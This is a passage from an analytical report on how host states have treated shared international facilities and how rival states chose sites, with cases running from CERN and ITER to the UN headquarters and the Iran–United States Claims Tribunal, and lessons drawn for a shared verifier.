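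The General Assembly then voted 143 to 0, without American participation, to ask the International Court of Justice in The Hague whether the United States was obliged to arbitrate. Within eight weeks the judges, one of them American, unanimously found that it was (*Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21*, 1988).

The United States had argued that no dispute existed yet because nobody had enforced the law. It later told the International Court of Justice that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely" while the matter was before an American judge. The Court held that whether a dispute exists is a matter of fact, and one side's denial does not change that. The UN had protested consistently and the United States had acted against the mission, so they were in dispute even though the United States did not defend its conduct under international law. Because the arbitration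 clause was meant to settle disputes without first going through the host's courts, the United States could not use its own lawsuit as a reason to delay arbitration.

The International Court of Justice had been asked only about the duty to arbitrate, so it did not decide whether closing the mission would be a breach. Its opinion was advisory, and the arbitration never took place. On 29 June 1988 a federal judge in New York, Edmund Palmieri, refused to order the closure. He ruled that a later statute overrides a treaty only when Congress has clearly shown that intent, and found that Congress had not done so. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

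The host gave way because of a ruling by its own judge. That protection depended on independent courts that would apply the treaty as domestic law, and Congress could have removed it by writing a clearer statute. A verifier whose host has less independent courts would need an arbitration procedure that works without the host's cooperation. One element of such a procedure is a rule, like the one in CERN's 2004 Protocol, that lets a third party appoint the host's arbitrator if the host does not. Section 21, by contrast, lets the President of the International Court of Justice choose only the third arbitrator, so the United States could block the panel by not appointing its own.

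### Leaving Egypt

In 1980 the International Court of Justice considered the opposite situation, in which members wanted to move an office away from its host. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a regional office in Alexandria, and its 1951 agreement with Egypt covered the office's privileges and immunities. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab states cut ties with Egypt and wanted the office moved to Amman, in Jordan. Egypt had done nothing to the office, but these states objected to its foreign policy, and some no longer wished to deal with an office on Egyptian soil.

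Under the 1951 agreement, either side could ask for a revision and, if talks failed within a year, end the agreement on two years' notice. CERN's agreement with Switzerland has a similar clause. States disagreed about whether the 1951 clause applied to moving the office. Some argued that the WHO could leave when it liked, because the clause covered only changes to privileges or because the office predated the agreement and did not depend on it. Others thought that the WHO would have to wait out the full period. The WHO's assembly asked the court for an opinion before deciding.

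The court did not base its opinion on that clause alone. It reasoned that an organisation and a state that have agreed to be guest and host owe each other cooperation and good faith, whatever the exact wording of their treaty. It derived three duties from this relationship. The WHO and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith about whether and how the office could move. If the WHO decided on a move, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and Egypt's interests. The side that wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice.

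The court did not set a notice period in months. It looked at the varying periods in other host agreements and the general law of treaties, but treated them only as indications. A reasonable period depends on the practical work that a move requires. The WHO office stayed in Alexandria at first and eventually moved to Cairo.

These duties bind the host as well. A government that ordered an international laboratory out within a week would have to explain why that was reasonable, even if its treaty contained no notice clause. Reasonable notice for a building full of specialised machines should be longer than for an office with files and desks. The opinion offers no protection against a host that uses the notice period to copy what it will soon lose access to, and it leaves open what happens if negotiations fail.

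The possibility that an organization will move can restrain its host. After the visa refusals of 2025, the Toda Peace Institute's *US Bars Palestinian Delegation* proposed that the General Assembly prepare to meet in Geneva whenever the host obstructs access. It acknowledged that a move at short notice would be difficult but said that even signalling the option would help. The Assembly had moved to Geneva for a meeting in 1988, when it needed only a hall and delegates willing to fly. CERN cannot make a similar threat because its tunnels cannot be moved.

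### Telescope time in Chile

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) is a treaty organisation of European states that builds its telescopes in Chile because the air over the Atacama desert is dry and still. Chile is its host but not a member. A 1963 agreement gave ESO immunities in Chile like those of the UN's regional commission in Santiago.

In 1988 the Chilean government gave ESO the land around Cerro Paranal, a desert mountain, for the Very Large Telescope, a group of four telescopes with mirrors more than eight metres wide. The Latorre family claimed the land and sued in the Chilean courts. ESO relied on its immunity, but an organisation's immunity does not settle who owned the land before it arrived. The lawsuit threatened to stop construction on a site that ESO had already begun to level.

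Chile's government had its own requests at the same time. American observatories in Chile already reserved a tenth of their observing time for Chilean astronomers, but ESO did not. ESO's Chilean employees also lacked rights they would have had under national labour law. In April 1995 ESO and Chile signed a supplementary agreement, which took effect in December 1996. It gave Chilean astronomers the right to up to 10 percent of the observing time on ESO's telescopes in the country, and ESO accepted principles of Chilean labour law for its local staff, including collective bargaining. The government later settled with the family, and the telescope went ahead.

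Chile made a lasting gain, and ESO gave up observing time at Paranal, which is valuable because it is scarce. The land dispute was a private claim that the government need not have arranged, but it strengthened the government's position in the talks because ESO needed its help to secure both the site and the immunity. A verifier's members should therefore settle the title to the land before construction begins.

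ESO could also meet Chile's terms without harming its own work, because telescope time is easy to divide and Chilean astronomers can use a tenth of it without affecting the rest. A state that hosts a verifier might similarly ask for jobs, contracts or a share of the computing time, and members could agree without weakening the verification. Letting the host see more of the findings than other members would weaken it.

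### Electricity

Immunity protects a facility least against a host that cuts off its supplies, but there is no major public case of a host doing this to CERN or ITER to win a concession. The European energy crisis of 2022 did show CERN's dependence on outside power. After talks with its French supplier, EDF, CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early, at the end of November, and planned to run them about 20 percent less in 2023 to relieve the grid. CERN's own Council approved the plan. If a hostile host asked for the same cuts, CERN would find it hard to refuse or to prove that the request was insincere, particularly if the whole country was short of power.

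### Eurodif and the uranium Iran did not get

France founded the company Eurodif in 1973 with European partners to enrich uranium for power stations. Its plant stood at Tricastin in southern France. Iran joined in the mid-1970s, when the Shah was planning a large nuclear programme. Iran lent about a billion dollars towards construction. Through a joint company with the French, it obtained a stake of about 10 percent and a right to the same share of the enriched uranium.

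After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government at first cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It wanted its loan back, and later it also wanted uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two sides fought over the money for more than a decade before settling in 1991. France repaid about 1.6 billion dollars including interest, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received any uranium.

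Iran withdrew from its own commitments first, so the Eurodif dispute was not simply a case of a host seizing its partner's property. The two governments were also in conflict over France's support for Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War. But Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason not to depend on enrichment abroad. A shareholder may own a tenth of a plant and still be unable to take its product out of the host country. France could settle the debt with money, but Iran could not freely buy the fuel elsewhere.

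Eurodif was an ordinary French company without treaty immunities, like the German company that runs the European XFEL. But even an inviolable plant would have needed French permission to export nuclear material, just as CERN needs it to export radioactive items. Partners who want to use a facility's product at home therefore need an explicit right to export it and, if possible, a stock of it outside the host's territory.

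### The monitoring stations that fell silent

A host can also withhold the information that a verifier exists to provide. The Vienna-based organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty receives data from a worldwide network of stations. Some measure ground shaking or low-frequency sound, and others filter air for radioactive particles. The state where a station is located usually runs it and transmits the data.

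On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site on the White Sea killed at least five nuclear specialists. American officials later attributed it to a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile. Two days after the explosion, the two radionuclide stations closest to the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Zalesovo in Siberia and Bilibino in the Far East, which lay where the wind might have carried any radioactive cloud, stopped on 13 August.

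The operators told the organisation in Vienna that they had communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data from the stations was voluntary. He had a legal argument, because the treaty has not entered into force. By 20 August the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, reported that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending the missing data.

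Nobody has published proof that Russia switched the stations off deliberately, but four failures within five days along the likely path of the cloud are hard to explain by chance. If the shutdown was deliberate, Russia probably wanted to hide what had exploded, and it lost little by trying. Stations elsewhere had recorded the blast's sound waves, so other states still learned of it, but they did not get prompt measurements of the particles, which could have identified the type of reactor or fuel.

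Methods for authenticating data, such as the chained system developed at Sandia, would have detected false readings, but they cannot recover readings that a station never sends. A host that cannot safely forge data may therefore prefer to withhold it, since it can always blame a technical fault. The members of a verifier could make withholding less attractive by agreeing in advance how to treat gaps in the data. For example, if an unexplained gap of more than a day gave the other side a right to inspect, the host would have a reason to keep sending data.

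### When the members make the decision

The governing body of an international facility, rather than the host state, sometimes decides to exclude participants. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia. The agreement ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their formal link to CERN. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna in Russia.

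France and Switzerland, CERN's host states, together held two of the more than twenty votes in the CERN Council, and neither had to refuse a visa for Russia's cooperation with CERN to end. Russia had never been a member, and its cooperation ran for fixed periods, so the Council could end it by not renewing it.

ITER kept Russia as a member, even though ITER is also on French soil and most of Europe opposed the invasion. The ITER Agreement does not provide for expelling a full member such as Russia, and Russia was making parts that the other members needed. A large ring magnet that Russia had promised reached Cadarache in February 2023, a year into the war.

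France hosted both facilities, so the host cannot explain the difference. Russia's status under each treaty and the other members' need for its contributions explain it better. A rival that joins a verifier as a full member, with no expulsion clause and with components that only it supplies, is much harder to remove than one with a renewable contract. This would be a disadvantage for the other members if the rival later broke the rules itself.

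### Pressure that leaves no record

Public disputes give a distorted picture of how hosts behave, because nobody notices when a host issues a visa on time or a delegation quietly decides not to apply. Leaving out the visas issued on time makes hosts look worse than they are. According to the United Nations, the American representative told a UN committee in 2023 that her government had issued 99 percent of the visas for that year's high-level week. But an average like this is a poor measure of leverage, because the refusals fall on the few people whose absence matters most to the host.

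Private pressure is also easy to miss when it succeeds. In Aboutalebi's case, the American representative said her government had first raised its concerns with Iran privately, "in the hope of a quiet resolution". She said that in earlier cases the government had told senior UN officials it would not tolerate certain individuals. If those approaches worked, the individuals never applied and no committee discussed them. Lee reports that the United States has also discouraged applications from leaders of states with which it was in conflict. According to *The Arafat Visa Affair*, the PLO seems to have asked informally in 1988 and received signs that the United States would grant a visa. If the signs had been discouraging, Arafat could have stayed away without being publicly refused.

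Delaying a visa has the same effect as refusing one. In 2013 the State Department said it had not denied a visa to Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, but his application was still under review and he did not travel. Mansour's withdrawal in 2026 would have looked like an ordinary change of candidate if nobody had leaked the cable.

A verifier could collect better evidence than the UN has by logging the request and reply dates for every visa, permit or delivery application and sharing the log with all its members. Members could then see a pattern of delays against one nationality before anyone had to make a formal accusation, though the log would not include candidates who never applied.

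## How have rival states settled where to put a shared facility?

The members of a shared facility have their best chance of securing money, posts or legal protection while several sites are still available, because a would-be host has to offer them something to win the project. Once they have built there, moving is expensive and the host can ask for more. The states that eventually lose the contest also have some power before the site is chosen, because the project usually needs their money.

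### Four sites for CERN

In May 1952 the provisional council planning CERN invited governments to offer sites by the end of July, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Denmark proposed Copenhagen, France proposed Longjumeau near Paris, the Netherlands proposed Arnhem and Switzerland proposed Geneva. The physicist Lew Kowarski led the group that compared the sites, and recalled in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that the local authorities had all answered the same questionnaire.

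When the council met in Amsterdam that October, the delegates agreed after a day of presentations that all four sites were technically suitable, and they spent the rest of the meeting on politics, according to *CERN* (2024), a short history by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics.

Denmark withdrew first. Other delegates considered Copenhagen cold, distant and too much the domain of Niels Bohr, the most famous Danish physicist, and the British decided that it was too close to Russia. In return for withdrawing, Denmark obtained CERN's theory group. The council expected the group to stay in Copenhagen for about three years, until Geneva had the necessary buildings, and it stayed until 1957. France dropped out next, mainly because many countries preferred a smaller and less dominant host.

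That left Arnhem, which the northern countries, Britain and Germany favoured, and Geneva, which France and Italy supported. Jan Hendrik Bannier, a Dutch delegate, said thirty years later that the French would have walked out if the dispute had dragged on, and that insisting on Arnhem "might have jeopardized the whole project". The Netherlands gave way, and the council chose Geneva unanimously. Bannier was on the losing side and may have remembered the concession as more of a sacrifice than it was. But France was one of the three largest contributors, so the others had good reason to take the risk of a walkout seriously.

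CERN's *Where to build?* gives more flattering reasons for the choice: Geneva's central location, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organisations already in the city. These reasons better explain why nobody objected strongly to Geneva than why it beat Arnhem, which was also in a small country and had the support of more delegations.

Switzerland paid very little extra to host CERN. According to Genève internationale's *CERN*, the canton of Geneva and the federal government provided land at Meyrin, and the government promised 4.5 million of the 120 million francs needed for equipment and buildings. That was just under 4 percent, while the Netherlands, which did not get the laboratory, pledged 3.65 percent of the cost. Nikhef mentions no compensation for the Dutch, though a Dutch physicist, Cornelis Bakker, ran the design of the first accelerator from Amsterdam and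 became CERN's Director-General in 1955.

### Swiss conditions and the vote in Geneva

Switzerland also set conditions. Strasser (2009) found in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* that being a likely site gave the Swiss government considerable leverage from the beginning. It instructed its delegates that the laboratory must be open to every European country, including those in the East, keep nothing secret and pursue only civilian science. The foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, was prepared to give up the laboratory if it became an organisation of the Western bloc.

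French and Italian delegates said privately that only Western European states should join, while Britain wanted to be able to admit the United States and the Commonwealth. The negotiators eventually agreed that any state could apply but that every existing member would have a veto. Poland could apply on the same terms as the United States, and France could veto either. Switzerland could defend this rule as neutral, and the other states gave up almost nothing in practice.

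The Swiss government needed that rule at home, because Geneva's voters could still reject the laboratory. The local branch of the communist Swiss Workers' Party collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative to ban it from the canton. Opponents feared that the laboratory would undermine Swiss neutrality and make Geneva a target for bombing. Supporters replied that the research was harmless and had no military purpose, and that there were already small accelerators in the middle of Zurich.

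Geneva's voters rejected the ban on 28 and 29 June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332, according to Commune de Meyrin's *1954. Le CERN s'installe à Meyrin*. Genève internationale gives 16,528 votes against the ban. On either count, about 69 percent sided with the laboratory, slightly less than the "over 70%" that Kowarski remembered.

The vote came eight months after the council had chosen Geneva and two days before governments began signing CERN's founding convention. A different result would have left them with a treaty but no site, and probably another fight over Arnhem. The other members could do nothing to reduce this risk. States choosing a site for something more controversial than an accelerator should keep their second choice available until the host has finished its own approval process.

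CERN took another risk by starting to dig on 17 May 1954. The convention did not take effect until that September, and CERN did not sign its headquarters agreement with Switzerland until June 1955, so it was negotiating its immunities while already building on Swiss land. Switzerland could have used this to demand stricter terms, but it granted wide immunities. Its foreign ministry often cited CERN as evidence of Swiss neutrality, and a dispute with the laboratory would have weakened that evidence.

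### Cadarache against Rokkasho

The contest over ITER lasted longer and cost the winner much more. Europe first had to choose between Cadarache and Vandellòs, in Spain. It nominated Cadarache in November 2003, and Spain received the headquarters of the agency that manages Europe's contribution. Canada, which had also offered a site, left the negotiations in December.

By then the talks had reached what the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) called a "stand-off" between Cadarache and Rokkasho in northern Japan. China and Russia supported Europe, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan. The parties were split three to three and had no procedure for outvoting anyone, so one candidate had to withdraw willingly.

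Europe and Japan made progress on ITER once they stopped arguing about the sites and discussed what the loser would get. Japan made a written proposal on this in September 2004, and the European Union replied in November. On 5 May 2005 they agreed on the ITER parties' *Joint Paper* (2005), which lists the duties and rewards of "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either, so each side could judge whether it could accept losing. Both may already have expected Europe's site, Cadarache, to win, in which case leaving out the names mostly spared Japan an early public defeat.

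On 28 June in Moscow, all six parties filled in the names. The ITER parties' *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (2005) made Euratom the host and Japan the non-host, on these terms:

| | Host (Euratom) | Non-host (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 50%, plus preparing the site | 10% |
| Supply of components | 40% | 20% |
| Staff posts | 40% | 20% |
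| First Director-General | Supports Japan's candidate | Proposes the candidate |
| Companion projects in Japan | Pays 339 million euros | Pays 339 million euros |
| Later demonstration reactor | Supports Japan's bid, if the project is international | Can bid with Europe's support |

In the most inventive part of the deal, Europe agreed to order parts worth a tenth of ITER's construction cost from Japanese industry and to pay for them out of its own half. Construction was then expected to cost about 5 billion euros, so the orders were worth roughly 500 million. They also gave Japanese companies experience of building a fusion reactor. The arrangement cost the other four parties nothing, which made it easier for them to accept.

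Japan also received the top post. In November 2005 the ITER parties' *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005) unanimously accepted Kaname Ikeda, Japan's ambassador to Croatia, as nominee for Director-General. A separate treaty between Euratom and Japan covers the companion projects, known as the Broader Approach. These projects gave a fusion research centre to Rokkasho, which had lost the bid to host ITER, and helped Japan build a smaller tokamak at Naka, which produced its first plasma in 2023.

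Europe also had to accept limits on its power inside ITER. The Joint Paper required a voting scheme that prevented the host from dominating. During construction Euratom has three votes, each of the other six members has one, and a decision needs six. Europe therefore needs three allies to pass anything. Although it pays almost half the cost, the other six can outvote it if they all agree. The main exception is its separate veto over matters of French safety law.

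Switzerland gave much less to host its laboratory than Europe did. A plot of land and an ordinary contribution were enough, because Switzerland's rivals were already under pressure to withdraw and it had the support of a state the project could not do without. Europe had to compensate its rival for withdrawing, because that rival had equal backing and plenty of money.

Staff posts and contracts are a convenient way to compensate a rival for not hosting a fusion laboratory, but they would need more care at a shared verifier. The rival's engineers could watch for misconduct by the host, which would reassure their government. But if the rival also supplied the machines, the host would worry about what was inside them.

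### Half, or five elevenths?

The French government's 2008 bill on ITER's headquarters agreement gives a lower figure for the host's share than the usual 50 percent. According to the Sénat, the European Union would pay 35.5 percent of construction and France another 9.1 percent, for a total of 44.6 percent.

Most of the difference arose because India joined in December 2005. The six existing parties' shares, one of 50 percent and five of 10 percent, added up to 100 percent, and India's share brought the total to 110. The members kept the same proportions but divided the cost into eleven parts, of which Euratom pays five (45.5 percent) and each other member pays one (9.1 percent). The European Commission explained that the members could later call on the extra 10 percent, divided in the same way, if ITER's Council agreed unanimously. Euratom's contribution would then reach half of the original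 estimate.

The French bill does not explain the gap of 0.9 percentage points between 45.5 and 44.6 percent. The difference may be the contribution of countries such as Switzerland that took part through Euratom without belonging to the European Union. There is no gap for operating and dismantling the reactor, where 27 percent from the European Union and 7 percent from France add up to the 34 percent that the Commission gives for Euratom.

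France, which hosts the reactor, pays 9.1 percent of the construction cost, as much as the United States or China, in addition to what its taxpayers contribute through the European budget.

### The missile-warning centre that never opened

On 4 June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches. They wanted to prevent either side from mistaking a harmless launch for an attack, as Russia's military briefly did in 1995 with a scientific rocket from Norway. They had already tried the idea at a temporary centre in Colorado. According to the Clinton Library, eighteen Russian military personnel worked there in case the date change to 2000 disrupted the warning computers.

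The permanent centre was a small project. The two governments planned to spend 7 million dollars renovating a schoolhouse north of Moscow and finish by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

Rival states have divided the benefits and burdens equally, so neither side lost out and needed compensation. Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Russia and the United States would each pay half the cost, appoint a head with equal powers, and receive the other's data. Russia kept a host's usual powers over entry. American staff needed Russian visas and, as a rule, had to request their papers at least 20 days ahead.

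However, the memorandum postponed two ordinary parts of a host-state agreement. Article 9 left taxes and customs duties to be settled once the two sides had defined the centre's design. Article 15 left liability for damage to later agreements and prohibited any construction beyond design work until they were in force, so the schoolhouse could not be converted into a warning centre before then.

By June 2008, the United States and Russia had still not agreed on liability and taxation for their Joint Data Exchange Center. A US State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes this failure as "an impediment" to the project since 2000. The Americans wanted Russia to give up claims against the US government, its staff and its contractors. When the Russians asked what damage they had in mind, the Americans mentioned a drunken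 visitor destroying computers, an accident in the car park, and a design defect that made the effects of a terrorist attack worse.

At that meeting the Russian lawyers provisionally accepted a waiver of claims between the two governments and a limited one for American officials. They refused to waive claims against contractors, who in their view should take out insurance and answer to Russian law. The head of the Russian delegation said his ministry could not justify immunity for private firms to the Russian parliament. Contractors at CERN also have no immunity.

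The Russians considered tax the easier problem, but their finance ministry had not yet approved the American text. One official wanted the exemption to cover "necessary" rather than "any" equipment, and to exclude contractors. The Americans replied that taxing their contractors could make the United States pay more than its half.

Liability and tax were therefore a cause of the failure, and because of Article 15, the liability dispute alone was enough to prevent construction. But two governments that badly wanted the centre would probably not have spent eight years on liability for minor accidents there. They had already agreed on liability for disposing of plutonium, which is much more dangerous, and the American draft borrowed from that text.

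Other evidence also points to a lack of political interest. A 2001 report carried by Fox News (2015) says the project lost momentum as President Clinton left office and his successor reviewed policy towards Moscow. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* cites an American admiral who listed cost-sharing among the unresolved issues. By 2008 the negotiators were also discussing a new site. Russia went to war with Georgia less than seven weeks after the lawyers' meeting, which made cooperation harder still. The centre had still not opened when the memorandum's ten-year term ended in June 2010.

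The legal dispute kept work from starting, and it went unresolved for lack of interest. This account rests mostly on American sources, and Russian records might show that other quarrels, such as the one over American missile defences, mattered more than this account suggests. A small drafting change would still have helped. If Article 15 had contained a temporary liability rule, the two sides could have built the centre in 2001, while their presidents' agreement was recent, and argued about contractors afterwards.

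### A fuel bank in a landlocked country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) completed a host-state agreement with Kazakhstan for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, although the site had a problem that the others lacked. The reserve is for states that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel for political reasons. It holds up to 90 tonnes at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan.

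Donors paid for most of the project, so Kazakhstan's costs were low. They gave about 150 million dollars, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and much of the rest from the United States and the European Union. Kazakhstan pays running costs such as electricity, heating and staff. There was no serious rival site, so nobody had to be compensated. Hosting was also less valuable to Kazakhstan than hosting CERN or ITER was to their hosts, since Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country and the Ulba plant had handled nuclear material for decades.

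The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the host-state agreement on 27 August 2015. The important term is that the IAEA owns the uranium. The IAEA also decides who may buy it, while the Kazakh operator stores it under Kazakh safety law. Unlike France in the Eurodif dispute, Kazakhstan agreed from the start that the uranium must be able to leave the country.

Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so its promise to let the fuel leave would be of little use if its neighbours refused transit. The IAEA therefore also signed transit agreements with Russia in June 2015, before the host-state agreement, and with China in 2017. The first delivery, from France in October 2019, crossed Russia by rail.

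Because the reserve has two routes, neither Russia nor China can cut it off alone. But both are large producers of enriched uranium, and a customer that had quarrelled with both would have to rely on the treaties. No state is known to have drawn on the reserve so far, so the arrangement is untested. A landlocked data centre would likewise depend on the states its cables cross, and its members would want agreements with those states before choosing the site.

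### Enriching uranium on international land

A uranium enrichment plant is harder to site than a store, because its centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Whoever controls the land could seize the plant and use it to make a bomb. Several governments have therefore suggested putting such a plant on land that no single state controls.

Germany made the most detailed official proposal in 2007, under its foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. A host state would hand administration of a piece of its territory to the IAEA. A group of interested states would pay for a commercial enrichment plant there, and the IAEA would supervise it and decide whether fuel could leave. The host would have no more say over deliveries than any other customer.

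No plant was built under the plan. Existing companies could already enrich more than enough uranium, so investors had little reason to build one. Many developing countries also suspected that such schemes would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants. The plan changed the law that applied on the site, but no drafting could prevent the host, whose army would be the nearest, from seizing the plant. A host that did so would be breaking a treaty, and the IAEA has no troops to stop it.

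In talks that Oman mediated in the spring of 2025, the United States and Iran discussed a uranium enrichment consortium that would include Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and perhaps other states. The United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium on its own soil, and Iran insisted on continuing. The consortium seemed to offer a compromise because Iran could take part in enrichment without having sole control of it.

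The United States and Iran could not agree on where to put the enrichment plant. According to press reports, the American proposal would eventually have moved enrichment out of Iran, while Iranian officials would consider a consortium only if the plant was in their country. Some reports mentioned an island in the Persian Gulf. If the island were Iranian, Iran could say that it was still enriching on its own territory, and foreign staff and inspectors could arrive by sea without crossing the mainland. If it belonged to another state, Iran would have a stake in a plant abroad, as it had with Eurodif.

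Putting the plant on an Iranian island would have reduced the American worry without ending it. Iranian forces could have occupied the island within hours, although the sea would have made it harder to remove the centrifuges unnoticed. Iran would have worried too, because an isolated offshore plant is easy to blockade or bomb.

On 4 June 2025 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, publicly rejected the American proposal. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks was due, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The United Nations reimposed sanctions on Iran that September, and in 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. The consortium plant remains a proposal. No choice of site could have settled whether Iran would be allowed to enrich uranium at all, and the debate over location had become another way of arguing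 about that.

### When the money is spent

Money that members have already spent at a site can decide where the next facility goes before states begin competing to host it. In the 1960s CERN planned a much larger accelerator at a second laboratory and asked its member states to propose locations. By early 1970 the project appeared deadlocked over the choice of site, according to *CERN Future Programme* (Europhysics News, 1970). Britain had already declined to take part.

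CERN's staff then suggested building the machine next to the existing laboratory. The old accelerator could feed particles into the new one, whose first experiments could use a hall already intended for other experiments. This plan needed only two thirds of the new money a separate site would have required, and no government had to see a rival's site chosen. It also made the members more dependent on France and Switzerland, which became hosts of the second machine without having to outbid anyone.

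Spending by the host has the opposite effect, because it gives the host something to lose. Europe has paid for almost half of a reactor whose cost has risen to several times the original estimate. If a French government stopped the work, it would waste more European money than anyone else's. Switzerland had put much less into CERN by 1954, so its partners had to rely more on its wish to keep the laboratory.

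Neither side had much to lose at the Moscow centre, because the ban on construction kept them from spending much money on it. Had they spent more, they might have persevered. Kazakhstan's fuel bank is an intermediate case. The IAEA could move the uranium elsewhere by train if the host became uncooperative.

The same timing affects what the losers receive. Denmark had its theory group in 1952, before anything existed in Geneva, and Japan received posts and contracts while Europe still needed Japanese components. Europe's promise to support a Japanese site for the demonstration reactor is weaker, because it applies only if that reactor is an international project. Japan will probably have delivered all its parts for ITER before anyone chooses that site, so it will have little to withhold if Europe withdraws its support. A state that gives up its bid should therefore ask for compensation that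 arrives before its contribution is complete.

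## Does a neutral host remove the danger?

Rivals who reject a site on each other's territory usually look for a country outside the dispute, and CERN lists Swiss neutrality among the reasons for choosing Geneva. The argument for a neutral host is that a country that does not care which side wins gains little from closing a facility, reading its files or changing its findings. It also has a reputation to protect, because governments bring their talks and organisations to a neutral country trusting it not to interfere.

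A host state can be neutral in two senses. In law, a neutral state stays out of a war and gives neither side military help. A permanently neutral state, such as Switzerland, has committed itself to this for every war and joins no military alliance. In a looser sense, a host is neutral if it has no stake in the dispute at hand. A host can be neutral in one sense but not the other, and the longest-lived institution that two enemies have shared is in a NATO country.

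### Two enemies in The Hague

The United States and Iran created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in January 1981, as part of the Algerian-mediated settlement that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The Tribunal decides claims by each country's citizens and companies against the other's government, and disputes between the two governments. Each state appoints three of the nine judges, and the other three come from third countries. The settlement put the seat in The Hague unless the two states agreed on another place. The Tribunal first met in the city's Peace Palace on 1 July 1981 and moved to its own premises in April 1982.

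Iran accepted the Netherlands as host although it was a military ally of the United States. Iran also accepted the Dutch central bank for the financial side of the settlement, as the Netherlands Government recorded in a separate agreement. A subsidiary of that bank held the account in which Iran had to keep money, starting with a billion dollars, to pay awards to Americans. The Netherlands could have done Iran a good deal of harm to help its ally, but there is no public sign that it tried.

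The Tribunal's own judges caused its worst interruption. In September 1984 two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and the Tribunal suspended its hearings until Iran replaced the two attackers. It went on to settle almost all of the nearly four thousand claims before it.

The Hague tribunal has also outlasted open war between its members. Smyth's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (February 2026) noted that Iran still had multibillion-dollar claims pending there against the United States. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A 34*, Iran appears to have since brought a new case over the American bombing of its nuclear plants in 2025. Disputes between the two governments about the settlement have no filing deadline, so Iran could still file one 45 years later.

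Both states had strong reasons to stay in the Tribunal. The settlement took the claims out of the courts of Iran, the United States and every other country, so a party that left had nowhere else to collect. The Americans could draw on the deposit, and Iran had large claims, many of them over weapons that the Shah had paid for and never received. The Tribunal's survival is good evidence that rivals can share an institution in a country allied with one of them, but weaker evidence for the value of neutrality, because the host was not legally neutral.

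### The clerk who sued the Tribunal

For its first nine years, the Tribunal had no full agreement with its host. At talks in November 1981, the three governments agreed only that its privileges and immunities would apply from 18 May 1981, the day it began work, until they concluded a full agreement. A dismissed employee soon tested whether this interim arrangement was enough.

Ary Spaans, a Dutchman, had worked in the Tribunal's registry since October 1981 under an oral contract. In February 1982 he refused a written one, which would have cut his pay by 6,000 guilders a year and let the Tribunal itself decide disciplinary disputes. That September, while he was ill, the Tribunal wrote to him that it no longer needed his services. He asked a court in The Hague to order the Tribunal to pay his salary until his job ended in the way Dutch law requires.

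The Tribunal claimed immunity, but in June 1983 the District Court rejected the claim and ruled that it could hear the case. A higher court reversed that decision thirteen months later. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the reversal in December 1985, holding that under international law an international organisation is, in principle, not subject to the host's courts in disputes directly connected with its tasks. Spaans had objected that, when he took the job, the Tribunal offered its staff no other legal remedy.

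He then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases for the European Court of Human Rights at the time. In *Spaans v. the Netherlands* (1988), the Commission held that because of the immunity, the Tribunal's staff decisions did not fall within Dutch jurisdiction, so the Netherlands could not be responsible for them. It did not ask whether he had another remedy, a question the Court treated as material in *Waite and Kennedy* eleven years later. A host's courts might therefore find it harder to dismiss such a claim today.

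The Supreme Court's ruling has outlasted the reasoning from Strasbourg. In February 2017 a Dutch district court relied on the ruling to hold two NATO headquarters immune when their treaty did not settle the point, according to Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters*. A shared verifier that opened before its treaty was ready could make the same argument in the Netherlands, but it would be unwise to plan on this. For more than a year the only ruling in the Spaans case went against the Tribunal, and a court elsewhere might not recognise an unwritten immunity.

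The Netherlands Government and the Tribunal's president agreed the fuller arrangement in September 1990 through an exchange of letters, *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de President* (1990). In some respects the text now in force is better than CERN's agreement with Switzerland. It has no general security reservation. If the Netherlands fails to appoint an arbitrator within thirty days of a request for arbitration, the Tribunal can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The award is binding. The Netherlands must also help foreign judges and staff to leave, "even in case of armed conflict", and provide transport if they need it.

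The Tribunal thus owed its early protection to independent judges and a cooperative foreign ministry. Neutrality does not guarantee either, and many countries in military alliances have both.

### Switzerland asks the labour office to leave

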